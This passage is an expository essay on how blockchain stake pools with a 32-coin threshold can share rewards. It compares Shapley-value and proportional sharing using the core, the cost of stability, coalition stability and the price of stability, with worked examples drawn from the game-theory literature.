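Lim's repair keeps the final shares but changes the payments made as members enter. Each member has an account balance for every group that might form on the way to the full pool. The balances in a group add up to what the group is worth, and the balances in the full pool equal the intended shares. Whenever someone enters, the pool pays each member the change in their balance. A member's payments then add up to the same total regardless of when they enter, so they gain nothing by waiting. Many sets of balances meet these conditions, and Lim also works out which voluntary payments stay closest to paying entrants what they add. In Pool A, nobody gets anything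 until the third member enters, and then each of the three gets 1/3.

The repair works for every game, but some payments may have to be negative. Suppose Pool A has paid its three members 1/3 each, and a fourth member then joins, turning it into Pool B. The newcomer should end up with 1/6, which has to come from the other members because the reward has already been paid out. If the accounts follow the Shapley value throughout, the two original 8-coin members each pay back 1/6, and the newcomer and the 16-coin member each receive 1/6.

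No other scheme avoids this in Pool B. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) restates an earlier result that identifies the games where a rule can meet three conditions at once: it never takes money back, it never rewards waiting, and it averages to the Shapley value in every group that forms. Pool A is one of these games, but Pool B is not.

An 8-coin member of Pool B should average 1/6 of the reward. In half of all orders, another 8-coin member arrives last, and the first member averages 1/3 in those orders from the split among the first three arrivals. Half of 1/3 is already 1/6, so each 8-coin member must get nothing when the 16-coin member arrives last. The 16-coin member then gets the whole reward. To remove the gain from waiting, the rule would have to pay the 16-coin member the whole reward in every order, but their average should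 be 1/2.

Aziz and colleagues instead give up the requirement that payments average to the Shapley value over all arrival orders. One of their rules divides each gain equally among the members present who are not powerless. The 16-coin member then gets 1/3 by arriving among the first three and 1/4 by arriving last, so they lose money by waiting. Their average over all orders is only 5/16.

A validator earns rewards repeatedly, so a real pool has a simpler option. It can divide each period's reward according to the Shapley values of that period's members. The two original 8-coin members keep the 1/3 they earned while the pool had three members, and their share falls to 1/6 only for later rewards. Within a period, nobody's share depends on when they joined, and anyone who delays joining misses the rewards paid before they join.

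## When would a group of members do better by leaving together?

In Pool B, [32; 16, 8, 8, 8], the 16-coin member and two of the 8-coin members together have exactly 32 coins, so they could run a validator without the third 8-coin member and keep the whole reward. Proportional sharing pays those three people 4/5 of the reward and the Shapley value pays them 5/6, so they would gain by leaving under either rule.

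The core is the set of divisions that leave no group in this position. If member $i$ receives $p_i$, and the payments are never negative and add up to 1, the division is in the core when

$$\sum_{i \in T} p_i \ge \rho(T) \quad \text{for every group } T \text{ of members.}$$

A group below the threshold would earn nothing alone, so it can't do better by leaving. A group that reaches the threshold could earn the full reward alone, so it would do better by leaving unless its members already receive all of it.

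### The core pays only essential members

In a threshold game, any division of the reward in the core gives nothing to members who are not essential, a result that Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) call folklore in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*. If the others can reach the threshold without a member, they must receive the whole reward, or they would do better by leaving together. That leaves nothing for the remaining member. If a pool has no essential members, everyone would have to get nothing while the payments add up to 1, so the core is empty.

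If a pool has essential members, any division that splits the whole reward among them is in the core. Every group that reaches the threshold includes all of them, so it already receives the full reward and could not earn more by leaving.

This gives a quick test for each rule. Proportional sharing pays every member, so it is in the core exactly when every member is essential, that is, when the surplus stake is smaller than the smallest stake. The Shapley value pays everyone except powerless members, so it is in the core exactly when every member it pays is essential. Whenever proportional sharing is in the core, the Shapley value is too.

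Some members can gain by leaving together under proportional sharing but not under the Shapley value. In the pool with stakes of 20, 20 and 5, the Shapley value pays the two large members half the reward each and the 5-coin member nothing, because that member's stake is never needed to reach the threshold. The large members can't get more by leaving. Proportional sharing pays them only 4/9 each, so both would gain by leaving together without the third member.

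When a Shapley division is in the core, it pays only the essential members and splits the reward equally among them, because the pool needs them all equally. In Pool B, the 16-coin member gets more than an 8-coin member only because the 8-coin members can replace one another. The division still pays those replaceable members, so it is outside the core. A threshold pool that uses the Shapley value therefore can't both reward a large staker for being harder to replace and ensure that no group would do better by leaving.

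There is no such short test for games in general. Dehez and Pacini (2024) list papers going back to 1993 on when the Shapley value lies in the core.

### Pools A, B and C

The last two columns of the table show the most that any group could gain by leaving and keeping a whole reward for itself.

| Pool | Essential members | Core | Largest gain, Shapley | Largest gain, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
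| A: 16, 8, 8 | all three | every division | 0 | 0 |
| B: 16, 8, 8, 8 | the 16-coin member | everything to the 16-coin member | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| C: 16, 8, 8, 8, 8 | none | empty | 2/5 | 1/3 |

In Pool A, every division of the reward is in the core, even one that gives 98% to one of the 8-coin members, because nobody can earn anything by leaving.

Pool B has the opposite problem. If an 8-coin member gets even 1% of the reward, the other three members can leave together and split that 1% among themselves. The small members undercut one another until none of them gets anything. Yet they hold 60% of the coins, and the validator can't run without at least two of them. If all three could commit to acting as one, the validator couldn't run without them, and any split between them and the 16-coin member would be in the core. The core doesn't reflect their power to withhold coins together because a group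 that only withholds its coins earns nothing. It is therefore more useful for finding who can undercut whom than for judging what each member deserves.

### What it would cost to hold Pool C together

When the core is empty, someone outside the pool could still keep the pool together by adding money to the reward on condition that nobody leaves. Bachrach and colleagues call the smallest amount that would be enough the cost of stability.

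For Pool C, let the 16-coin member receive $a$ and the four 8-coin members receive $s$ in total. The small members can reach 32 coins by themselves, so $s$ must be at least 1. The 16-coin member can also reach 32 with any two of them, and two of them receive $s/2$ on average, so $a + s/2$ must be at least 1. The total is therefore

$$a + s = \left(a + \tfrac{s}{2}\right) + \tfrac{s}{2} \ge 1 + \tfrac12 .$$

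Paying the 16-coin member 1/2 and each of the others 1/4 meets every condition and adds up to exactly this total, so the cost of stability is half a reward.

These payments are each member's stake divided by the threshold, 16/32 and 8/32. Paying every coin 1/32 is stable in any pool, because a group with at least 32 coins then receives at least one full reward. The subsidy required is the surplus stake divided by the threshold. Pool B would need 1/4 of a reward under this method, although it can be stable with no subsidy if the 16-coin member gets everything. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the method never pays out more than twice the smallest stable total. A pool of two members with 31 coins each comes close to that limit, paying out 62/32 of a reward where one reward is enough.

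A pool of $n$ people with no essential member always needs a subsidy of at least $1/n$ to keep a group from leaving. The best-paid member gets at least $1/n$, so with a smaller subsidy the others would receive less than 1 in total. They could get 1 by leaving together, because they can reach the threshold without that member.

It is unclear who would pay this subsidy. Pool C uses 48 coins to run one validator, and a protocol that wants many validators has no reason to reward people for leaving 16 coins idle in it. The cost of stability is more useful as a measure of how strongly the members are tempted to leave.

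To check whether its division of the reward is stable, a pool has to find the group with the lowest total payment among those that reach the threshold. If stakes are whole numbers of coins, a table of the lowest payment for each possible total stake does this quickly. For stakes with many digits, Bachrach and colleagues prove that checking stability is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

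Another response to an empty core is to use the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969. This division minimises the largest gain any group could make by leaving, then the next largest, and so on. It pays the members of Pool A 1/3 each, as the Shapley value does. In Pool B it gives everything to the 16-coin member, because no group can gain by leaving a division in the core. In Pool C it gives the proportional payments, 1/3 and 1/6 each, since no division can keep every group's gain below 1/3.

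### Leaving for a pool that uses the same rule

Under the core, a departing group can divide its gains however it likes. In the model of Kiayias and colleagues, all pools use the same rule and members don't renegotiate, so a group that leaves Pool B must share its reward by that rule in the new pool.

Suppose the 16-coin member and two 8-coin members of Pool B consider leaving to form a pool identical to Pool A. Under proportional sharing, the large member's payment would rise from 2/5 to 1/2 and each small member's from 1/5 to 1/4, so all three would gain by leaving. Under the Shapley value, each small member's payment would double from 1/6 to 1/3, but the large member's would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. The large member would refuse, and no group can reach 32 coins without that member. Pool B therefore stays together under the Shapley value, even though the Shapley division is outside the core.

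The same idea applies to a network with several pools. A division of the stakers into pools is stable if no group of them, from one pool or several, could form a new pool in which they would all earn more. A stable division may leave some stakers without a winning pool.

Stability is much easier to reach when a rule fixes the split in advance. Suppose three people have 16 coins each, and any two of them can run a validator. If they can bargain over the split, no arrangement lasts, because at least one member of any pair gets less than the full reward, and the person left out can offer that member more. If a rule always splits a pair's reward equally, the person left out can't offer more, so any pair is stable.

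Bachrach and colleagues point out that, in the bargaining version of this example, holding one particular pair together by paying only its members would require adding a full reward, so that each member got 1. Paying the outsider 1/2 to stay out would be enough, because everyone would then have 1/2 and nobody could gain by forming a different pair.

### Proportional sharing always allows a stable division

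Under proportional sharing, a staker with $a$ coins earns $a/m(S)$ in a winning pool $S$ with total stake $m(S)$. Since $a$ is fixed, the best pool for the staker is the one with the smallest total stake that reaches the threshold. Every staker ranks pools this way, so the members of a pool never disagree about whether another pool would be better.

You can build a stable division by finding a group with the smallest total stake among those that reach the threshold and making it a pool. You then repeat this with the remaining people until they can't reach the threshold together.

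Suppose that some group $G$ wants to leave and form a new pool. Take a member of $G$ whose current pool formed earliest. When that pool formed, everyone in $G$ was still available, so $G$ was a candidate and its total can't be smaller than that pool's. The member would therefore earn no more in $G$. If nobody in $G$ belongs to a winning pool, then $G$ can't reach the threshold, since otherwise the process would not have stopped.

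The proof requires only that every set of stakers contains a group that all its members like at least as much as any other group they could join within that set. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez introduced this condition, called the top coalition property, in 2001. It guarantees a stable division in many other settings.

A stable division may not be good for the network. Suppose six people have 23, 23, 23, 11, 11 and 10 coins. They could run three validators, each with one 23-coin staker and one of the others. But the three smaller stakers have exactly 32 coins between them. If they leave to form their own pool, the two with 11 coins raise their payments from 11/34 to 11/32, and the one with 10 coins goes from 10/33 to 10/32. Each gains at most about two percentage points. The 23-coin stakers can then run only one validator, and one of them is left with nothing. Nobody in the three-pool arrangement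 would gain by moving alone, but every stable division of these six people has two winning pools.

Under the Shapley value, the three-pool arrangement is stable. Each pool has two essential members, who get half the reward each. Any other pool also has at least two members, because nobody has 32 coins, so it can't pay all of them more than half. The same argument applies to any division in which everyone belongs to a winning pair. The two-pool arrangement is not stable under the Shapley value, because the 23-coin staker who has no pool can offer half the reward to someone who gets a third in the pool of small stakers.

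### Shapley payments divide the members over pool size

The Shapley value doesn't always help, because it can make members of the same pool disagree about which pool is better. The 16-coin member prefers Pool B to Pool A, while the 8-coin members prefer A. Under proportional sharing, they all prefer A.

If only the four members of Pool B are available, both pools are stable under the Shapley value. Once Pool A has formed, the 16-coin member can't form Pool B without the two small members, who refuse. Once Pool B has formed, the small members can't return to Pool A without the 16-coin member, who also refuses. Which pool they end up in depends on how they started and on whether a pool can turn away a new member.

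With some other stakes, no division is stable. Shenoy's *On Coalition Formation* (1979) gives an example equivalent to four people with stakes of 20, 12, 12 and 12 and a threshold of 32. The 20-coin staker can reach the threshold with any one of the others, and the three 12-coin stakers can reach it together.

| Pool | The 20-coin member gets | Each 12-coin member gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 12 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
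| 20, 12, 12 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 20, 12, 12, 12 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 12, 12, 12 | not a member | 1/3 |

Suppose the three 12-coin stakers form a pool and get 1/3 of the reward each. The 20-coin staker offers one of them a pool of two, where each would get 1/2, and that staker accepts. The other two now earn nothing, so they would accept 1/6 each to form a pool with the 20-coin staker, whose share would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The 12-coin staker who accepted the first offer is then left out and earns nothing. All three 12-coin stakers would now do better by returning to their original pool, where the cycle starts again. A pool of all four is also unstable, because the 12-coin stakers would leave it to earn 1/3 each.

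Under proportional sharing, the same four people could settle on a pool of 20 and 12 coins, which exactly meets the threshold. The 12-coin member gets 3/8 of the reward, more than the 1/3 they would get by pooling with the other small stakers.

The cycle depends on people being short-sighted. A 12-coin staker who foresaw being dropped might turn down the offer of half the reward and keep the 1/3. Shenoy's model compares only the payments before and after a single departure.

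The same thing can happen with stakes that look more like those of a real pool. Suppose one person has 31 coins and thirty-two people have one coin each. The large staker needs any one partner to earn the reward, and the small stakers can earn it on their own only if all of them join together. No division of these 33 people into pools is stable under the Shapley value. If the large staker has six or more partners, each partner gets less than 1/32 of the reward, and they leave to form a pool of all the small stakers. If there are five partners or fewer, the large staker does better by replacing them with everyone who was left out.

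### When a stable division exists under the Shapley value

Shenoy proved that three people can always reach a stable division under Shapley payments. He also listed the games with up to four players in which two separate groups can't both win. Only one of these has no stable division, the game with stakes of 20, 12, 12 and 12.

He traced the trouble to what he called the paradox of smaller coalitions. When a winning pool removes a member and still wins, a remaining member's payment can fall, although one would expect it to rise or stay the same. This is the reverse of the paradox of new members. In the pool of 20, 12 and 12, for example, removing a 12-coin member cuts the 20-coin member's payment from 2/3 to 1/2.

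If the paradox never occurs among a set of stakers, and no two separate groups of them can both win, a stable division exists. In this division, the winning pool has as few members as possible, say $t$, who get $1/t$ each. Suppose a group wanted to leave for a better-paying pool. That pool would contain a smallest winning group of $r$ members, who would get $1/r$ each by themselves. Without the paradox, they would get at most $1/r$ each in the larger pool. Since two separate groups can't both win, at least one of these $r$ members is also in the original pool, and would gain by leaving only if $1/r$ were greater than $1/t$. This is impossible because $r$ can't be smaller than $t$.

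Dimitrov and Haake (2006), in *A note on the paradox of smaller coalitions*, weakened the condition to allow the paradox as long as every winning pool contains at least one smallest winning group whose members would all earn at least as much in a pool of their own. The weaker condition is still demanding, because any pool with one essential member and another who is paid but replaceable fails it. An essential member belongs to every winning group, so the Shapley value pays that member more when the pool contains more such groups. Pool B fails the condition, but its members can still reach a stable division, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Dimitrov and Haake give the German parliament as another such case.

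All these results assume that the stakers can't support two winning pools, so they apply only to groups with fewer than 64 coins in total. They describe a small circle of potential partners better than an open network. In a large network, a 12-coin staker who is left out could look for another 20-coin staker. If everyone paired up this way, all the pools would be winning pairs and the division would be stable.

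Shenoy also proposed a repair, which is to calculate the Shapley value once for all the stakers together and have each pool divide its reward in proportion to those fixed numbers. In his example the numbers are 1/2 for the 20-coin staker and 1/6 for each of the others. A pool of 20 and 12 would then pay 3/4 and 1/4, while the three 12-coin stakers would get 1/3 each in their own pool, so they prefer that pool, and it is stable. Like proportional sharing, the repair works because everyone prefers the pool with the smallest total of a fixed quantity. An odd side effect is that the most powerful staker ends up with nothing, because their claim is too large for anyone to want them as a partner.

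### Evidence from mining pools

A related kind of instability appears in Bitcoin mining, although it has no threshold like the 32 coins. Lewenberg and colleagues model miners whose blocks reach one another with some delay. When two blocks appear at nearly the same time, only one joins the accepted chain and earns a reward. A large pool is more likely to extend its own block next, so it wins more of these conflicts and its share of the rewards exceeds its share of the computing power. In their example, two miners hold 55% and 45% of the power, and the larger one's share of the rewards approaches 100% as delays grow relative to the time between blocks.

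They prove that no division of three or more miners into pools is stable, however the pools share their earnings, if blocks take some time to travel between pools, blocks travel fast enough within a pool, and no miner has half of the computing power. The main step resembles the argument about the best-paid member of a pool with no essential members. It leaves out the miner who is most overpaid relative to their share of the computing power. The remaining miners together receive at most their share of the rewards, measured by computing power, and they hold more than half of that power. They could all gain by forming a single pool, because it would be the largest in the network and would earn more than its share.

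That version lets any group of miners leave and form a pool together. Lewenberg and colleagues also prove instability when the only possible moves are part of a pool breaking away or a pool merging with all or part of another. With only two miners, the only stable division gives each what they would earn alone.

Lewenberg and colleagues checked the approximations behind a simpler version of the model by simulating networks of 3, 10 and 20 equal miners, with about half in one pool. The pool's simulated share of the rewards was higher than their estimate, which strengthens the case that its members would want to leave the others behind. But the proofs show only that some gain exists, not that it is worth the trouble. They note that large pools have only a small advantage when blocks are far apart, and Bitcoin still aims for one block every ten minutes. They expected more pool switching if the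 network processed many more transactions.

Leonardos and colleagues studied whether small miners gain by merging, not whether a group gains by leaving. The prize in their model is control of the network. No division of that prize is in the core unless one miner has more than half of the resources, because otherwise no miner is essential to winning it.

If every miner belongs to the ocean, each percentage point of the resources earns 1% of the prize. If miners with 20% of the resources then merge, the formula for one large staker gives them 20/80, or 25%, of the prize, which is 1.25% per point. The remaining miners' share falls to about 0.94% per point. Miners can therefore gain by merging even in a network that starts with no large miners.

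Milnor and Shapley found that a large newcomer earns the same amount per unit as ocean members did before it arrived, and concluded that there was no incentive for a new large player to form. Leonardos and colleagues reply that newcomers should compare this amount with what they would earn by joining the ocean separately, since joining separately also changes the values. In a simulation with two existing miners who held 6 and 4 units and an ocean of 90, newcomers did better as a single miner. When the existing miners held 55 and 5 units, newcomers did better separately, although small miners then had a stronger reason to join the largest one.

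Leonardos and colleagues also calculated the value per unit of resources for the main mining pools, using the distribution of blocks in March 2019. Larger pools generally had a higher value per unit in both Bitcoin and Ethereum, which still used mining at the time. They warn that these values leave out ethical commitments, preferences and practical constraints. The values also measure influence over the whole network, not income, so they can't show that members of a 32-coin pool would earn more by merging.

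## Which pools form when each staker chooses where to go?

A single staker can change pools without the agreement that a group needs to leave together. Kiayias and colleagues modeled these individual moves in 2025. In their model, every staker picks a pool, no pool can turn anyone away, and all pools use the same sharing rule. Kiayias and colleagues count the winning pools because a blockchain depends less on any one party when more pools help run it.

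### One giant pool is always an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is an arrangement of pools in which no staker gains by moving alone to another pool or a new one. Kiayias and colleagues consider only arrangements in which every staker belongs to a winning pool.

Some equilibria are very inefficient. If all the stakers in a network are in one pool, anyone who leaves has less than the threshold and earns nothing. So nobody gains by leaving, however small their payment, under any sharing rule that never charges members money. A network with a million coins would then run only one validator, although it has enough coins for 31,250 validators of 32 coins each.

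The worst equilibrium therefore doesn't help compare sharing rules, so Kiayias and colleagues compare the rules by their best equilibria. The price of stability is the largest possible number of winning pools divided by the number in the best Nash equilibrium. A value of 1 means that some equilibrium has as many winning pools as the coins allow, and a value of 2 means that the best equilibrium has half as many.

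They expect stakers to end up at or near the best equilibrium, because the total reward grows with the number of winning pools. The model doesn't derive this assumption about behaviour. For instance, everyone in the giant pool might prefer a network with many pools, but no one can start the change alone.

### Six people who could run two validators

Suppose one person has 24 coins, five people have 8 coins each and the threshold is 32. (Kiayias and colleagues use units of 8 coins, so the stakes are 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the threshold is 4.) The total is 64 coins, exactly enough for two pools. The only way to form both is to pair the 24-coin staker with one 8-coin staker and put the other four together.

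The pair needs both members to reach the threshold, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2 of the reward. If the 24-coin staker instead joins the pool of four, that pool has 56 coins and the staker gets 3/5. The partner left behind then earns nothing, so they join the larger pool too.

| | Winning pools | 24-coin staker | Partner | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pools | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
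| The 24-coin staker joins the four | 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 1/10 |
| The partner follows | 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The giant pool is the only equilibrium, so the price of stability in this example is 2. The 24-coin staker gains nothing lasting by moving, because their payment returns to 1/2 once the partner arrives. By then the other five people have lost one whole reward between them. A Nash equilibrium depends only on whether a staker gains from the next move, so a staker who looked one step further would have no reason to move.

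Under proportional sharing, both pools last because no staker gains by switching. The 24-coin staker gets 3/4 in the pair and would get 24/56, or 3/7, in the larger pool. Each 8-coin staker gets 1/4 and would get 1/5 after switching.

Under the Shapley value, the two pools are unstable only because entry is open. No group of these six people could leave and form a new pool in which all its members earned more, but the 24-coin staker can join a pool whose existing members would then lose more than half of their income. The giant pool is stable against any move by one person, but the four small stakers could leave together and each raise their payment from 1/10 to 1/4.

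### Why proportional sharing loses no pools

Kiayias and colleagues prove that proportional sharing has a price of stability of 1 for any set of stakes. This holds because a move that increases a staker's own reward never turns a winning pool into a losing one.

Suppose everyone is in a winning pool, and a staker with $a$ coins gains by moving from a pool with total stake $M$ to one with total stake $R$. The staker's payment rises from $a/M$ to $a/(R+a)$, so $R + a < M$, or equivalently $M - a > R$. The pool the staker left still has more than $R$ coins, and $R$ coins were already enough to win, so both pools win after the move.

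Each move also makes the pools more even, because the totals $M$ and $R$ become $M-a$ and $R+a$, which are both larger than $R$. For example, if two pools have 56 and 32 coins, an 8-coin member of the larger one can raise their payment from 8/56 to 8/40 by switching. The pools then have 48 and 40 coins, and no other 8-coin member gains by making the same switch.

If the pools' totals are listed from smallest to largest, the first number that changes after every such move has gone up, so the same arrangement can never come back. A finite number of people can form only finitely many arrangements, so the moves must stop at an equilibrium. If they start from an arrangement with the most winning pools possible, they end at an equilibrium with the same number. Kiayias and colleagues instead take the most even of the arrangements with the most pools and show that nobody in it could gain by moving.

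Cao and Yang (2009) studied this game in *Selfish Bin Covering*, before it was applied to blockchains. Each player chooses a bin for an item, a bin pays out once its contents reach a minimum size, and the players in it share the payout in proportion to item size. This is the same game as a stake pool with proportional sharing. They proved that the best equilibrium fills as many bins as possible and that the worst can be arbitrarily bad. They regretted having found no application and suggested payments based on power indices as a topic for later work.

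In their version, finding the largest possible number of filled bins is NP-hard, so it is difficult to tell how far an arrangement is from the best one. Cao and Yang give a quick procedure that turns any arrangement into an equilibrium without reducing the number of filled bins. But if the starting arrangement has few pools, the equilibrium may have few as well.

### The Shapley equilibrium with an ocean of small stakers

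The Shapley value does better in large networks than in the six-person one. Kiayias and colleagues consider a few large stakers and very many small ones, and look for an equilibrium in which no pool has more than one large staker. They think this pattern is natural for a blockchain, since each large staker is then the only member of their pool with much to lose.

Let a large staker with stake $a$ share a pool with small stakers who hold $k$ coins in total, where $k$ is at most $h$. The remaining small stakers form pools of their own with $l$ coins each. Small stakers can go anywhere, so a coin of theirs must earn the same in both kinds of pool. It earns $(h-a)/k^2$ with the large staker and $1/l$ without, which gives

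$$k^2 = l\,(h-a).$$

The large staker gets $(k+a-h)/k$ in this pool and would get $a/l$ after moving to a pool of small stakers. For the large staker to stay, the payment must be at least as large as the alternative. Replacing $a$ with $h - k^2/l$ turns this condition into

$$k^2 - lk + l\,(l-h) \ge 0.$$

If $l$ is at least $\tfrac43 h$, this is true for every $k$, so no large staker wants to join the small ones. When $l = \tfrac43 h$, the left side is $(k - \tfrac23 h)^2$, which is zero only for a staker with two thirds of the threshold. That staker is indifferent between staying and leaving.

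So the pools of small stakers hold 4/3 of the threshold, and a large staker attracts small stake of

$$k = \sqrt{\tfrac43\,h\,(h-a)}.$$

With a threshold of 32 coins, the pools of small stakers hold 42.7 coins each. A staker with 16 coins attracts 26.1 coins, for a total of 42.1, and earns 38.8% of the reward. The same staker would earn 37.5% in a pool of small stakers and only 26.3% in another 16-coin staker's pool. Kiayias and colleagues show that no large staker would gain by joining another's pool, as long as all the large stakers hold more than a quarter of the threshold.

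The last two columns of the table show what the same staker would get under proportional sharing, in this pool and in a pool of exactly 32 coins.

| Large staker's stake | Small stake attracted | Shapley payment | Proportional share of this pool | Proportional share of a full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.6 | 28.2% | 24.6% | 31.3% |
| 16 | 26.1 | 38.8% | 38.0% | 50.0% |
| 21.3 | 21.3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
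| 24 | 18.5 | 56.7% | 56.5% | 75.0% |
| 30 | 9.2 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 93.8% |

The two rules give nearly the same shares within a pool. Kiayias and colleagues calculate that the large staker's premium over the proportional share is always between 0 and 0.05 of the reward. The premium is zero for a staker with two thirds of the threshold and approaches 0.05 for one with just over a quarter.

But the premium is measured in a pool that the Shapley value has made larger than necessary. Under proportional sharing, the best equilibrium of a big network has pools of barely more than 32 coins, and a 16-coin staker would get nearly 50% of a reward instead of 38.8%. Every other large staker in this equilibrium would also get more. Their Shapley payment is $1 - \tfrac34 (k/h)$, and their proportional share of a full pool is $1 - \tfrac34 (k/h)^2$, which is larger because $k < h$. Small stakers also lose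 under the Shapley value, since each of their coins earns 2.3% of a reward instead of 3.1%. On a real blockchain the loss may be smaller, because the reward per validator can rise when there are fewer validators.

### How much the result depends on its conditions

If no pool is larger than 4/3 of the threshold, the network has at least about three quarters of the largest possible number of winning pools. Kiayias and colleagues bound the price of stability by 4/3 plus a margin that shrinks as the ocean grows. The margin is needed because the coins left for small stakers' pools rarely divide evenly. For example, 1,000 leftover coins make 23 pools of about 43.5 coins.

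The proof also requires every large staker to hold more than a quarter of the threshold and less than all of it. A large staker with less than a quarter would attract more than 32 coins of small stake, and a different payment formula would apply. A quarter of the 32-coin threshold is 8 coins, which Kiayias and colleagues give as Rocket Pool's minimum for operators. Rocket Pool later lowered its minimum to 4 ETH, so the theorem does not cover some of its operators.

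No better bound is possible. Suppose the network has a single large staker, who holds 21.3 coins, and any number of small stakers. If the small stakers formed pools of exactly 32 coins, the large staker would earn 42.3% in their own pool and could get 66.7% by joining one of the others. The large staker would stop gaining from such a move only if all those pools held 42.7 coins. One person with 21.3 coins can therefore cut the number of pools in the best equilibrium by a quarter, even in a network with millions of coins.

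This is hard to believe as a prediction. After the large staker's move, each small coin in the new pool earns a third of what it did before, so the small stakers leave for other pools until the large staker is back at about 42.3%. As in the six-person network, the gain lasts only until the others react. The 4/3 is correct if a pool must withstand every move that brings an immediate gain, but pools closer to 32 coins might well survive among people who expect such reactions.

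#### Small stakers with whole units

Real small stakers hold more than a negligible amount, and the equilibrium changes when their stakes come in whole units. Suppose one person has 16 coins and many others have 8 each. The best arrangement is Pool A (16, 8, 8) and pools of four 8-coin stakers, all exactly full. Under the Shapley value, the 16-coin staker earns 1/3 in Pool A but would earn 2/5 by joining a pool of four, turning it into Pool C.

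The 16-coin staker has no reason to join a pool of five 8-coin stakers, because they would get only 1/3 there. A member of such a pool earns 1/5 and would get 1/6 by joining Pool A or another pool of five. So Pool A and any number of pools of five form an equilibrium. No equilibrium has pools of four. The 16-coin staker would join one unless having more small partners raised their own payment, but then each partner would earn at most 1/6 and would leave for a pool of four, which would pay 1/5. In a large network, the price of stability is therefore close to 5/4.

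Kiayias and colleagues conclude from the same example that the price of stability can be at least 1.5, because their equilibrium conditions give pools of six. But those conditions allow the small stakers' pools to have either five or six members, and the paper's construction gives most pools five, so the example supports a bound of 1.25. Smaller units of stake bring the figure closer to the 4/3 of the ocean. For example, with a threshold of 300 units and one staker who holds 200, pools of one-unit stakers need at least 399 members.

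They prove an upper bound of 2 on the price for whole units by constructing an equilibrium in which no pool holds more than twice the threshold. The theorem requires that all the large stakers have the same stake and that the network has at least $(2h-1)^2$ one-unit stakers plus another $h+1$ for each large staker. With one-coin units and a threshold of 32, that is 3,969 small stakers plus 33 for each large one. The six-person network reaches a price of exactly 2, but it has five small stakers and the theorem would require 54. It is still an open question whether the price can come near 2 in a large population.

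#### Squares and square roots of stakes

Kiayias and colleagues also tested rules that pay in proportion to a power of the stake. Using the square can result in far fewer pools than the total stake allows. Suppose one person has 31 coins and 962 people have one coin each, which is enough for 31 pools. The 31-coin staker needs a partner, and a single partner would get 1/962 of the reward. The partner stays only if joining any pool of small stakers would pay no more, which requires each of those pools to have at least 961 members. The best equilibrium therefore has two pools, and the price of stability grows without limit as the threshold increases.

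Square roots have the opposite effect on the six-person network. A member of the pool of four could raise their payment from 25% to 26.8% by joining the 24-coin staker and their partner, and the pool of four would then fall below the threshold. Again, the giant pool is the only equilibrium. But in networks with very many one-coin stakers, the price of stability under square roots is at most about 33/32, which is better than the Shapley value's 4/3. The square-root rule still rewards splitting a stake.

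### Do the moves ever stop?

Stakers eventually stop switching pools under both proportional sharing and the Shapley value, which the existence of a good equilibrium doesn't guarantee by itself. Under proportional sharing, they stop because each move makes the pools more even, while under the Shapley value they stop for a different reason.

*Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2010) studies workers who keep changing companies as long as their pay rises. In one version, each company divides its profit by the Shapley value, and the switching always ends. The argument extends to stake pools using Hart and Mas-Colell's potential, a number for each pool that falls by a member's Shapley payment when that member leaves. When someone moves, the old pool's potential falls by their old payment and the new pool's potential rises by their new one. Each profitable move therefore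 raises the sum over all pools by exactly what the mover gains, so no arrangement can recur.

In the six-person network, the sum of the potentials is 3/4 with two pools. It rises to 17/20 when the 24-coin staker moves and to 19/20 when the partner follows, while the number of winning pools falls from two to one. Under the Shapley value, every selfish move increases this sum, so the moves eventually stop, but the number of winning pools can fall along the way. Under proportional sharing, profitable moves between winning pools never reduce the number of winning pools.

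The result covers only stakers who move one at a time. Stakers who move in groups can still cycle through the same pools without settling, as those with 20, 12, 12 and 12 coins do under Shapley payments.

Augustine and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium of their game achieves at least half of the largest possible total profit. That guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a worker adds less to a larger team. A staker who takes a pool from 31 coins to 32 adds far more than one who joins an empty pool. Without diminishing returns, an equilibrium can fall far below half of the largest possible total, as the giant pool does.

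#### A related game with no equilibrium

Shapley payments don't guarantee an equilibrium in every game of this kind. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) consider a platform where each person decides whether to contribute, for example by making videos, and bears a private cost if they do. The platform divides the whole of a fixed budget among the contributors in proportion to their Shapley values.

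They construct an example with four people in which somebody always wants to change their mind. In one version the costs are 1/4, 1/6, 1/5 and 1/3 of the budget. Person 3 always wants to take part, and the others go round in a circle:

- With 1 and 3 taking part, 2 joins, and then it no longer pays 1 to stay.
- Once 1 has left, 4 joins, and then it no longer pays 2 to stay.
- Once 2 has left, 1 comes back, and 4 leaves. Only 1 and 3 remain, as at the start.

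Each switch gains the staker less than 1% of the budget, so a small switching cost would stop the cycle. The cycle is still surprising, because Shapley payments guarantee that an equilibrium exists in many similar games.

The problem arises because the platform divides each Shapley value by the total value of the group. That total changes whenever someone joins or leaves, so the potentials no longer track what a person gains. A threshold pool doesn't have this problem because its total is always 1 when it pays anything. If each staker also had a fixed cost of taking part, subtracting the participants' costs from the sum of the potentials would give a number that still rises with every profitable move. The example is therefore a reason for caution in other uses of the Shapley value, but it doesn't cast doubt on the equilibria of stake pools.

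Anagnostides and colleagues recommend paying people in proportion to what the group would lose without them. This rule always has an equilibrium in their setting, but it does not work for a threshold pool. In Pool A, the group would lose the whole reward without any one of its three members, so the rule would pay out three times the reward, while in Pool C it would pay nothing.

### Closed pools, breakaway groups and rival rules

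The model leaves out several things that people in a real network could do, and some of them affect the comparison between the rules.

Pools are hard to start when nobody has joined one and everyone has fewer than 16 coins, because no two people can reach 32 together and so nobody can earn anything by moving alone. Someone has to bring the members together, as Lido and Rocket Pool do on Ethereum. Kiayias and colleagues leave the questions of how pools form and how quickly this process reaches a good equilibrium to later research.

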